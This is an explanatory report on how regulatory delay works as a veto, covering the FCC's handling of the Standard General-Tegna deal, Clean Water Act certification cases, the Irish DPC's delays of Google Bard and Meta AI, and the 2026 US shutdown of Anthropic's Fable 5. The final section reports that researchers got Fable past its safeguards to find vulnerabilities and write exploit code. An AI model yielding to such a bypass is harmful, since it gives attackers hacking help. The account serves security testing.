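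The companies appealed the order to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 3 April the court dismissed the appeal as "incurably premature", according to Cablefax (2023), because FCC staff had issued the order and the full commission had not yet ruled on it. The companies had also asked the court to make the commission decide by 28 April, which would have left judges a few weeks to review a refusal. The court declined on 21 April. NextTV's *Court Denies Appeal To Force FCC Decision on Standard General-Tegna Deal* reported that the court found no unreasonable delay and no "crystal clear" duty for the commission to decide without a hearing.

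Five days later the administrative law judge, Jane Halprin, met the two sides to plan the hearing. The companies cited the merger's end date of 22 May in asking to finish by 17 May, and argued that the documents they had already filed were enough. Their opponents and the FCC's Enforcement Bureau wanted six months to gather evidence and another six for motions and other filings. In her *Order Summarizing Initial Conference* (2023), Halprin concluded that at least some new evidence was necessary and that the hearing could not finish by 22 May. Because the merger might not survive past that date, she suspended the hearing to avoid wasting time and told the companies to report by 1 June whether it had.

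Tegna terminated the agreement on 22 May and said Standard General's side owed it a $136 million fee. The FCC closed the case on 1 June without deciding whether the merger would have raised bills or cut jobs.

Kim later sued the FCC, Rosenworcel and others, alleging that they had conspired in a "pocket veto" because he was the wrong kind of minority buyer. A judge dismissed the suit, calling the allegations of past discrimination "weak at best" and finding no imminent future injury, according to The Desk's *Appeals court rejects Soo Kim challenge over failed TEGNA acquisition* (2026). The appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2026. The suit was about discrimination rather than delay, so it did not settle whether the FCC had waited too long. Courts had rejected Kim's earlier challenge in 2023 because the FCC had not finished its review, and they rejected this one partly because the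 injury was in the past.

### Outlasting the applicant

Under the drug law of 1938, the FDA had to act before a deadline or thalidomide would have gone on sale. In these mergers, the deadline worked against the applicant. A regulator that can delay past a fixed date has a veto, and can use it without making a decision or giving reasons that a court could examine.

A regulator's delay can work as a refusal even if the regulator does not intend it to. The FCC had legal grounds for a hearing, the appeals court followed its usual rule about staff decisions, and Halprin had a sensible reason not to begin work that she could not finish. Together these steps had the effect of a refusal. The companies said publicly that the hearing could not finish in time, so the FCC must have known the likely result, but that does not prove it wanted it.

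An approaching end date also gives the regulator bargaining power. Standard General offered its commitments in December 2022, within about a month of the surcharge starting. Qualcomm likewise submitted proposals to SAMR, which still found the latest ones inadequate. Each month of waiting makes a company that stands to lose the whole deal more willing to make concessions. NuScale similarly found it cheaper to change its reactor than to keep arguing.

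The veto is weaker if the applicant can move the date. Qualcomm and NXP had moved theirs in April 2018 and could have moved it again, to SAMR's deadline in October. Burt (2018), in *Qualcomm to Spike NXP Deal in Wake of U.S.-China Trade War*, called the July deadline self-imposed. But waiting would have tied up Qualcomm's money and plans for almost three more months, and SAMR might still have withheld approval or asked for yet another filing. McDermott advises companies in this position to agree on a flexible end date and a reasonable fee in case SAMR fails to act. Standard General had less room to move its date because its lenders' commitments were expiring too. AI developers also plan release dates, but missing one does not normally cancel the product.

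Tegna's next sale shows that the effect of delay depends on the default outcome. Nexstar, a larger broadcaster, agreed in 2025 to buy Tegna for $6.2 billion. FCC staff, now under a different administration, approved the sale on 19 March 2026, and the companies closed the deal that day. Opponents asked the full commission to review the approval and appealed to the D.C. Circuit. In *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), the court dismissed their appeals in July because the commission had not yet ruled, the same reason it had given Standard General. The commission expected to rule by the end of the year.

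This time the wait favoured the buyer, Nexstar, because it already owned the stations. In April a federal court in California limited that advantage by ordering Nexstar to keep Tegna's stations separate while an antitrust case continued. An appeals court heard the challenge to that order on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). If the Nexstar deal survives, Tegna will have become part of a group of 265 stations three years after delay stopped its sale to Standard General.

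## Dams and pipelines: when courts restart the clock

The FCC faced no consequences when its 180 days for Standard General's merger ran out, but the deadline in Section 401 of the US Clean Water Act is binding. Anyone who wants a federal licence for a project that may discharge into a river, such as a hydroelectric dam or a gas pipeline, must first ask the state to certify that the project will meet the state's water quality requirements. The state can block the licence by refusing, but it loses that power if it "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable period, at most one year after receiving the request. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issues the licences for dams and interstate gas pipelines, and also rules on whether a state has waited too long.

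States found two ways to extend the one-year limit. Some told applicants that their requests were incomplete and argued that the year had not yet begun. Others had applicants withdraw their requests shortly before the year ended and resubmit them, which supposedly started a new year. Federal appeals courts rejected the first method in March 2018 and the second in January 2019. When the parties wrote their briefs for the second case, 27 of the 43 licence applications at FERC were waiting for a state to act, four of them for more than a decade.

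### New York's incomplete pipeline request

Millennium Pipeline wanted to lay 7.8 miles of pipe to a new power plant in Orange County, New York. The pipe would cross several streams, so the company needed a certificate from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation. The dates below come from the Second Circuit's *New York State Department of Environmental Conservation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2018).

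| Date | What happened | Days since receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2015 | The Department received the request | 0 |
| 7 December 2015 | It called the request incomplete until FERC had assessed the project's environmental effects | 14 |
| 9 May 2016 | FERC issued its assessment | 168 |
| 17 June 2016 | The Department called the request incomplete again and asked for more information | 207 |
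| August 2016 | Millennium answered | 252–282 |
| 9 November 2016 | FERC approved the pipeline, with conditions to meet before construction | 352 |
| 23 November 2016 | One year had passed | 366 |
| 30 August 2017 | The Department denied the request | 646 |

The Department admitted that Millennium had fully answered its second notice, but said it still had until at least 30 August 2017 to decide, apparently counting a year from the last answers. It took all of that time, then refused because FERC's assessment had left out the project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions.

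FERC ruled that the state had waived its authority, and the Second Circuit agreed. The law starts the year at "receipt of such request" and does not mention complete requests. The judges reasoned that if the year began only when a request was complete, a state could decide when it had enough information and keep asking for more indefinitely.

The Department warned that a strict limit would force premature decisions, undermine public comment and flood the courts with appeals. The judges replied that a state could deny an incomplete request without prejudice, as the NRC did with Oklo, and then help the applicant revise it. A denial counts as acting, so the state keeps its authority.

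The Department had good reason to wait for FERC's assessment. The Department's final objection is harder to defend, because the assessment had been available to it for more than 15 months before it complained about the gap. The delay also left the streams with less protection, because New York lost the chance to attach conditions to a certificate for Millennium's stream crossings.

### The Klamath dams

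In the second case, the applicant wanted the delay. PacifiCorp, a power company, ran a series of old dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. Its licence expired in 2006, and it asked both states for certificates that year. FERC let it carry on under annual interim licences, although the dams did not meet modern environmental standards.

In 2010 PacifiCorp, the states, several tribes and other groups agreed on a plan to retire dams by 2020. PacifiCorp accepted interim environmental measures and funding obligations. The agreement also required the company to withdraw and refile its certificate requests as often as necessary to keep the states from losing their authority. Every year PacifiCorp sent a one-page letter withdrawing its request and resubmitting it unchanged.

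The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the agreement. In May 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their authority. FERC refused two years later. The tribe went to court, which put the case on hold while the parties tried a revised agreement. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the tribe in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), six years and eight months after the tribe's request to FERC.

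The judges held that PacifiCorp's letters were not new requests. The original request had been ready for review for more than a decade, and the states had agreed in writing not to act on it, which the court called "deliberate and contractual idleness". If such agreements were valid, states could use them to delay federal licences indefinitely. FERC objected that a waiver would be futile because it would have to deny the licence, and PacifiCorp would then need new state certificates to remove the dams. The court answered that practical worries could not override the statute, and that a waiver would at least give the tribe a chance to negotiate.

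In December 2019, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as the law firm Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case* reports. Crews removed four of the dams in 2023 and 2024 under the revised settlement, so it is unclear whether the ruling sped up the removal.

### What later courts allowed

*Hoopa Valley* concerned a written agreement, and the judges declined to say how different a resubmitted request must be to start a new one-year review period. FERC at first applied the decision broadly. In 2019 it found that California had waived its authority over a Placer County Water Agency project, although the state and the agency had no written agreement to delay.

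Courts then narrowed it. In *North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality v. FERC* (2021), the owner of a small dam had withdrawn and resubmitted its request while the state continued its review. The Fourth Circuit found too little evidence that the state had coordinated the withdrawal and resubmission with the owner. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *California State Water Resources Control Board v. FERC* (2022). Three applicants in that case had not finished the environmental review that California law required, so they withdrew their requests to avoid a denial, and the state merely went along.

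In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit accepted that California had acted in time by denying requests without prejudice, even though it did so twice for the same projects. In *Village of Morrisville v. FERC* (2025), the same court found no waiver where a Vermont village withdrew its requests on its own initiative.

A state therefore risks losing its authority if it arranges the delay, but not if the applicant withdraws for its own reasons. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because an applicant that knows a denial will come in the last week of the year may withdraw without being asked.

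### The rules of December 2026

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed its rules for section 401 of the Clean Water Act with each recent administration. Its 2023 rule let states help decide what a request must contain before the clock starts. In January 2026 it proposed returning largely to its stricter 2020 rule, according to Troutman Energy Report's *EPA's Proposed CWA 401 Rule Narrows Scope of State Reviews* (2026).

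EPA (2026) announced the final rule on 2 December. It takes effect on 2 February 2027, according to ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it* (2026). Under the rule, states may no longer ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests, though an applicant that expects a denial can presumably still withdraw unprompted. A single federal checklist determines when a request is ready for review. States may consider only whether the discharge itself will meet water quality requirements, so an objection like New York's about greenhouse gases would fail.

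EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, said some states had "weaponized" certification to block or delay projects. Save the Clean Water Act's campaign website, *Polluters want to gut the Clean Water Act*, counters by citing an EPA figure showing that states denied only 0.6% of Army Corps permits under section 401. That figure is weak evidence about delay because it leaves out withdrawn requests and requests still pending. The Army Corps also handles many routine permits that nobody would expect to take a decade.

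Congress also intervened, passing a broad permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). In *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Bookbinder (2026) criticised a 9 November draft that would have required a state that denied a certificate to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no change or reasonable condition could make the project acceptable. Ordinarily the challenger has to show that an agency was wrong.

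In a memo published by C2ES Action (2026), a group that supported the bill, a law firm found that the heightened standards of evidence in the text the Senate passed on 19 November were probably meaningful but "by no means insurmountable". The standards could still make it harder for states to follow the Second Circuit's advice to deny incomplete requests, because a state that lacks information about a project will struggle to prove that no condition could fix it. If the courts apply the standards to denials without prejudice, a state with an inadequate file may have to either issue a denial it cannot defend or grant a certificate it has not properly considered.

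### Suing over unreasonable delay

Most regulators do not lose their authority by missing a deadline. An applicant can instead ask a federal court to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". Judges usually apply six factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*:

1. A "rule of reason" governs how long the agency may take.
2. A timetable in the statute can show what is reasonable.
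3. Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court considers what more urgent work the agency would have to put aside.
5. The court considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The court need not find any bad motive.

The sixth factor helps applicants, who can rarely prove why an agency is slow. The fourth often helps the agency, especially if it is short of staff, because a court that moves one application to the front of the queue pushes the others back. The third can help either side. A drug company might point to patients waiting for treatment, and the regulator to patients an unsafe drug would injure.

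Winning a lawsuit over delay only forces the agency to decide. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges can order an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but cannot tell it what to decide. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit ordered EPA to respond to a 2007 petition to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos. The agency proposed to grant the petition, then denied it in 2017 under a new administration.

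These cases are also slow. Conservation groups asked FERC in 1997 to consult wildlife officials about the effect of dams on fish in the Snake River basin. The groups went to court in 2003, and in June 2004 the D.C. Circuit gave FERC 45 days to answer. In *TRAC*, the judges kept the case open and had the FCC report on its progress, but set no deadline for a decision.

An applicant can also sue the wrong body. Millennium first asked the D.C. Circuit to make New York decide, but in June 2017 the court dismissed the case because only FERC could remedy the delay. The company had to start again at FERC, seven months after the state's one-year review period had ended.

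### Silence as approval

A law that treats silence as approval avoids most of these problems. The applicant does not have to prove a motive or persuade a judge that the wait was unreasonable. The regulator, which controls the clock, bears the consequences of delay, and it must put any objection in a decision that the applicant can challenge. This is the best argument for such laws, and it is strong where officials have been using questions to avoid deciding.

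A deadline does little to constrain a regulator that can stop the clock at will. FCC rules on small changes to existing mobile phone masts limit this power. A local government has 60 days to decide. It can stop the clock by calling the application incomplete, but it must list everything missing within 30 days of receiving the application, and later notices cannot add new items. Suppose a company applies on 1 March 2027, the city sends its list on 21 March and the company answers fully on 20 April. The city then has 40 days left. If it has said nothing by 30 May, the permit takes effect once the company notifies the city in writing.

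The main objection is that a regulator facing such a deadline may refuse too quickly or let an application through unread. Experience under section 401 supports the first worry. States including California have denied requests without prejudice to gain time, according to Mondaq's *EPA Proposes Limitations to States' Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power*. The applicant then files and waits again, much as it would after a withdrawal, although it has a decision to challenge.

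Approval by default is more dangerous when nobody has examined the application. Under the FDA's old 60-day rule, a drug could go on sale because the agency had overlooked its application. Section 401 is safer because a state that doesn't respond loses only its own chance to object, and FERC still has to review the project. California's Permit Streamlining Act has another safeguard, which requires public notice before a building project can be approved by default.

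Treating silence as approval therefore suits decisions that officials can easily reverse, such as allowing an antenna that a city can later order a company to take down. A regulator can't undo the harm from a dangerous drug. For products like that, treating a long silence as a refusal is safer because nothing reaches the public unexamined.

### Disputes that last weeks

For a company whose product will be out of date in a few months, most of these remedies come too late. The court that turned down Standard General in April 2023 acted within weeks, but courts in delay cases can refuse a request quickly much more easily than they can grant one quickly. FERC took 56 days to grant Millennium's request for a waiver, and the company could ask only after a full year had passed. Approval by silence can work in time if the law sets the deadline in weeks and limits clock-stops, as the rules for phone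 masts do.

Emergency orders are faster, but they mostly preserve the existing situation. After FERC told Millennium that it could start building, New York asked the Second Circuit on 30 October 2017 to stop construction. The court temporarily paused construction while FERC reconsidered the waiver, then lifted the pause on 7 December, 38 days after the state's request. A company can similarly ask a court to suspend a regulator's ban on its product. If the regulator has only asked questions, a judge can suspend only the demand for answers, and doing so matters only if the company is legally obliged to reply.

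## Google Bard and Meta AI in the European Union, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 Google was about to launch its AI chatbot, Bard, in the European Union, and no law required it to wait for permission. Ireland's privacy regulator sent it a list of questions, and Google delayed the launch by about a month. A year later Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, postponed training an AI model on Europeans' posts after the same regulator raised concerns. That delay lasted eleven months. These are the first clear cases in which a regulator held back a major AI product without issuing an order.

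### A regulator that does not approve products

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) enforces the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company uses personal data in several EU countries, the regulator in the country where it has its main European base takes the lead. For Google and Meta, that regulator is the DPC, which must still take account of objections from its counterparts elsewhere in the EU.

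The GDPR does not generally require a company to get a product approved before launch. The company must decide for itself whether its use of personal data is lawful. If the use is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must first write a data protection impact assessment, which identifies the risks and explains how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the company must consult the regulator before using the data, and the regulator has up to eight weeks to give advice, or fourteen in complex cases. Otherwise the company may launch without a mandatory waiting period or a review clock.

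*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published by the Data Protection Commission (DPC), describes the DPC's pre-launch talks with companies as voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries. But a company in those talks knows that the DPC can open an inquiry, order it to stop using the data, and fine it.

### Bard's missing paperwork

In mid-June 2023 the DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said Google had recently told the regulator that it would launch Bard in the EU that week. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, Doyle said the DPC had received no detailed briefing or supporting documents, had urgently asked for them, and had sent Google further questions. He added that "Bard will not now launch this week". Gizmodo quotes Doyle as saying that the missing documents included an impact assessment.

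A month later Doyle gave a slightly different timeline. In The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023), he said Google had told the DPC in May that it planned to launch in June, and that the DPC had sent its detailed questions then. On either account, Google gave the DPC at most a few weeks' notice.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was also questioning Google at the time, and its letter gives an idea of what such questions look like. On 15 June the ICO (2023) asked for any impact assessments of Bard or of PaLM 2, the language model behind it, and for information on at least eight other points. Google had until 6 July to reply. A company that had already done its assessments could have answered much of the letter by attaching them.

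Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July. According to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023), Google had changed Bard so that users could find out how their data was used, opt out of some uses, and choose whether Google could save or review their conversations. Google reportedly gave regulators an impact assessment but did not publish it, and Bard still stored users' activity for up to 18 months by default, according to CPO Magazine. Google also agreed to review the service and report to the DPC after three months.

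The DPC had only stopped raising objections that Google thought worth delaying the launch for, although Business Post's *Google's Bard to be launched in EU* called this outcome an approval.

The regulator seems to have asked its questions in good faith. The law requires an impact assessment for risky uses of data, so asking for one was relevant. The request came late because Google had given so little notice, and Google launched Bard once it had answered the questions and made its changes.

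### ChatGPT launched without asking

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 without restricting it by country, according to TRPlane's *Google delays its AI chatbot in the EU after regulator concerns*. In spring 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop using Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

That interruption was about as long as Bard's delay, but it affected only one country, and Italians had already been using ChatGPT for four months. By July OpenAI was letting people in the EU opt out of having their data used for training, according to Fortune (2023). Users therefore ended up with similar choices from OpenAI as from Google, even though only Google had waited. OpenAI also had several months to win European customers before Bard arrived, although the DPC's questions account for only one of those months.

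### Meta's eleven months

Meta planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Most of the dates below come from the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Meta told the DPC about its plan |
| 6 June 2024 | The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in about ten countries |
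| 14 June 2024 | The DPC welcomed Meta's decision to pause |
| 26 June 2024 | Meta's original date for using the posts |
| September 2024 | The DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, for an opinion |
| December 2024 | The Board issued its opinion |
| February 2025 | Meta sent the DPC revised documents |
| Spring 2025 | Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the EU |
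| 21 May 2025 | The DPC published Meta's concessions |
| 27 May 2025 | Meta's new date for starting the training |

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) went further than asking questions and asked Meta to pause. In June 2024 the DPC described the pause as Meta's decision, but its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that Meta had agreed to the DPC's request. The British regulator had also asked for a pause, according to the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), but neither regulator had issued an order.

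Meta complained of a "step backwards for European innovation", according to Silicon Republic. The company argued that it needed local posts to teach its models about European languages, cultures and trending topics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Pauses European GenAI Development Over Privacy Concerns* reported that the pause also prevented the launch of Meta AI in Europe.

The regulators were responsible for much of the wait. The DPC had known about the plan since March but did not ask for the Board's opinion until September, and the Board did not issue it until December. The opinion gave Meta its first general criteria that every EU privacy regulator was supposed to apply. Before then, the DPC could tell Meta what worried it but could not say with confidence what would satisfy all the other regulators. The DPC was less clear about what it needed from Meta than it had been with Google. It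 was probably genuinely uncertain, since it asked for the opinion.

Meta made these concessions:

- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them longer to respond.
- It made its objection form easier to use, ensured that it worked inside the apps and across Europe, and kept it available for more than a year.
- It told users how to make all their old posts private, which would keep them out of the training data.
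- It improved its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering both the training data and the model's output.
- It updated its impact assessment and its legal case for using the posts.

Meta could use an adult's public posts without asking for consent, unless that person objected or made the posts private. Privacy regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg warned users in April 2025, according to Euronews (2025). A German consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked a court in Cologne for an emergency order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta's new start date.

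The DPC also required Meta to report on how well its safeguards were working. In May 2025 the DPC expected that report in October. According to the DPC's annual report, published in June 2026, Meta's report is now due once Meta has completed a training run with European data, so the deadline depends on Meta's schedule.

### What the delays achieved

Bard's month-long delay gave users clearer information and more control. It did Europeans little harm because they could use ChatGPT in the meantime. Google could probably have made the same changes after the launch, as OpenAI did.

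Meta's delay is easier to justify. Removing one person's posts from a model already trained on them is very hard, so an objection form is much more useful before training than afterwards. In 2024 users had only a few weeks to object before the planned start. By May 2025 the form had been available to them for over a year. The DPC has not said how many people used it, so the benefit is hard to measure.

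Europeans went without Meta AI for most of a year, though they had other assistants. The pause in training does not fully explain the wait. Meta eventually launched the assistant before its new date for training on European posts, without the local data it had called necessary, and could perhaps have done so earlier. Euronews reported that Meta blamed "regulatory unpredictability".

Both cases were regional delays, in which a company holds a product back in one place while offering it elsewhere. Bard was already available in 180 countries when the DPC intervened, according to Business Post's *EU launch of Google's AI tool delayed by Irish regulator*. Google could keep improving it and attracting users there. A regional delay therefore harms a company less than a worldwide one and does little to slow the development of its next model.

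A delay that applies only in the EU can still protect privacy, because Meta did not train its AI on Europeans' posts during the delay. It would be much less useful against a model that helped people to make weapons or break into computers, because someone outside the EU could use the model to attack people inside it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's questions to Google and Meta concerned personal data, not dangers of that kind.

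Most of the DPC's work on AI ends in improvements rather than long delays. The Data Protection Commission (2026) says it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and that most of these contacts led to recommendations. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the DPC's supervision decisions involved transparency, which broadly means telling people what a company does with their data. Better notices are useful but do not usually require a company to change its model.

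LinkedIn's changes went further. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it wanted to start training AI models on its members' data that November. After discussions, it reduced the amount of data it would use, shortened the period the data would come from, and improved its measures for excluding users under 18. Its notice of about eight months gave the two sides time to settle these changes before the planned start.

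### Why Google and Meta waited

Fines are a weaker threat than they look, because a court must confirm each one before it becomes payable and companies can spend years contesting it. By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

A court order to stop using data is a greater threat because it can come quickly. Elon Musk's social network X did not wait, and was using Europeans' public posts for its chatbot, Grok, when the DPC made an urgent application to Ireland's High Court in August 2024. By early September, X had agreed to stop permanently, Newsday reported. According to the law firm William Fry, this was the first time the DPC had used its power to make such an application. Meta had paused two months before the application, so it was responding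 to a power the DPC had not yet used.

Waiting also gave the companies some protection from regulators in other countries. Noyb had complained about Meta in about ten of them, and Italy had shown that a national regulator could interrupt a service on its own. A company that satisfied the DPC, and through it the other regulators, was less likely to face separate disputes. The protection was incomplete because the DPC never declared Meta's training lawful. The DPC wrote in its annual report that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data.

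A company can also pause at the DPC's request without admitting that it has broken the law. Meta has gone to court, however, when faced with a formal finding. In December 2025 it challenged a preliminary draft decision on a 2018 complaint about access to personal data, with possible fines of up to €430 million. It lost in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). A request to pause gives a company much less to challenge, and the company can stop cooperating if the wait becomes too expensive.

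The Data Protection Commission (DPC) itself values this informal power. Its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), an application for an international privacy award, describes tools ranging from recommending a pause to obtaining court orders. The DPC was still using the gentler tools in late 2026. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages collected through AI agents, but promised not to after the DPC told them plainly that such training would break the law. A clear objection can settle a matter in weeks, whereas Meta waited six months just for the regulators' general criteria.

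### The PaLM 2 inquiry

On 12 September 2024, fourteen months after Bard's European launch, the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google had carried out any impact assessment the law required before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2.

A similar question had delayed Bard. Google had reportedly given regulators an impact assessment in 2023, but an assessment of a chatbot does not necessarily cover the earlier work of building the model behind it. The month of questions had improved the information and choices that Bard offered its users, but had not settled whether Google met its obligations before developing PaLM 2.

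By the time the inquiry opened, Google had largely replaced PaLM 2 with its Gemini models, as GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* noted. The DPC's annual report does not list the inquiry among the large cross-border cases that ended or reached a key stage in 2025. A finding against Google could still bring a fine and influence how the company documents later models, but too late to affect Bard's launch.

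Another Google case shows how long a formal inquiry can take. The DPC began investigating Google's use of location data in 2020 and fined the company €403 million in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). Google was challenging the fine in court by November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). If the PaLM 2 inquiry takes as long, the decision will come in 2031, more than seven years after Bard arrived in Europe.

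## The US government and the frontier models of June 2026

Ireland's privacy regulator persuaded Google and Meta to hold back AI products in Europe without issuing an order. In June 2026 the US government persuaded OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models everywhere, also without an order. OpenAI offered them to only about 20 customers for the first 13 days. But two weeks before it persuaded OpenAI, the government had issued a legally binding order that made OpenAI's rival Anthropic switch off its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

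| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the government used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an order inviting developers to share advanced models before release | A request |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nothing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone | An export control |
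| 26 June | The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 | An exemption from the control |
| 26 June | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers | A request |
| 30 June | The department lifted its controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day | A conditional withdrawal |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally | Informal clearance |
| 1 August | The administration finished its framework for future reviews | A request |

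### An invitation to share models

Officials had been worried since the spring, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed Washington by describing a cyber weapon. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sacks accepted there was some truth in the warning. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an early draft of the president's order required 90 days of testing, but that the White House scrapped it in May.

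The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is much weaker. Under it, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

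It therefore imposes no standstill, and by default the company may release its model. The government has no decision to make when the 30 days end, so they are not a review clock either.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March 2027 and shares it with a group of banks and power companies on 31 March. The order sets no limit on how long those companies have the model to themselves, so a developer that cooperates fully could wait much longer than 30 days to sell it to everyone else.

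Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not have gone further and required permits without a statute. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department used an existing statute.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic built Fable for general use and made it refuse many requests related to hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

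At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

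Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments review ordinary licence applications. No other department formally reviewed this letter, which helps to explain how the government could act within three days of the release.

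The letter changed the default outcome. On Friday morning Anthropic could sell Fable to anyone, but by the evening it needed permission to sell it to much of the world. Anthropic had never had a reason to apply for a licence, so Lutnick had not refused one.

### What the government feared, and what Anthropic fixed

The administration cited national security. Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter. The warning followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

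If that technique had given every Fable user the full hacking abilities of Mythos, the government would have had good reason to act before asking questions, since the model was already on public sale. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown doubted much of the letter's legal reasoning but thought the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

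Anthropic disputed that the technique was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because no company can make its safeguards impossible to bypass. Anthropic later tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

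Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models present. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. Kessler told Congress that the government had made its own assessment, and pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unless the government publishes that assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether the government found something that Anthropic and Stamos missed. On the public evidence, shutting down both models was an overreaction to this bypass.

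By 15 June Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting officials, and they were due at the Commerce Department that day. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model. It also wrongly blocks more requests from legitimate users doing ordinary programming.

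The company made wider promises as well:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a common security standard for the industry.

The early access may do more for safety than the new classifier, because government testers could find a serious bypass before the public has the model. But the shutdown also harmed security, since organisations that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost it for two weeks.

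On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement, and Anthropic restored Mythos to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. These organisations got Mythos back before the public got Fable, although Mythos has fewer safeguards. That sequence makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who is using the model.

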